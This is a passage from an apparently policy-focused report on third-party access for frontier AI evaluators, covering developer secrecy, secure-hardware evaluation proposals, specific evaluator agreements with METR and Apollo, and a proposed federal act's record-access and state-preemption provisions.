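**Developers who refuse to share.** A split review needs the company's records even more than an ordinary review does, because only those records remain if the cleared group disappears. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study that drew on 39 experts, found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without information they need. It recommends giving each evaluator only the access a test requires, for a limited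 time.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system in which evaluators study a model's internal computations on secure hardware without seeing its raw parameters, the numbers a competitor would need to copy it. The system also limits how much information evaluators can take out.

The agreements with METR and Apollo show that some developers will share a lot, but only on terms they accept. METR is so far the only evaluator at Anthropic's highest level of access, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, but it cannot publish what it learns only from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Any of these developers could decline to renew its agreements.

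The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give assessors unredacted records, with fines of up to $1 million a day. But it would also stop states from imposing new audit and transparency duties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the California and Illinois laws among the Act's targets. If a future administration licensed only friendly assessors, states could not require developers to hire others.
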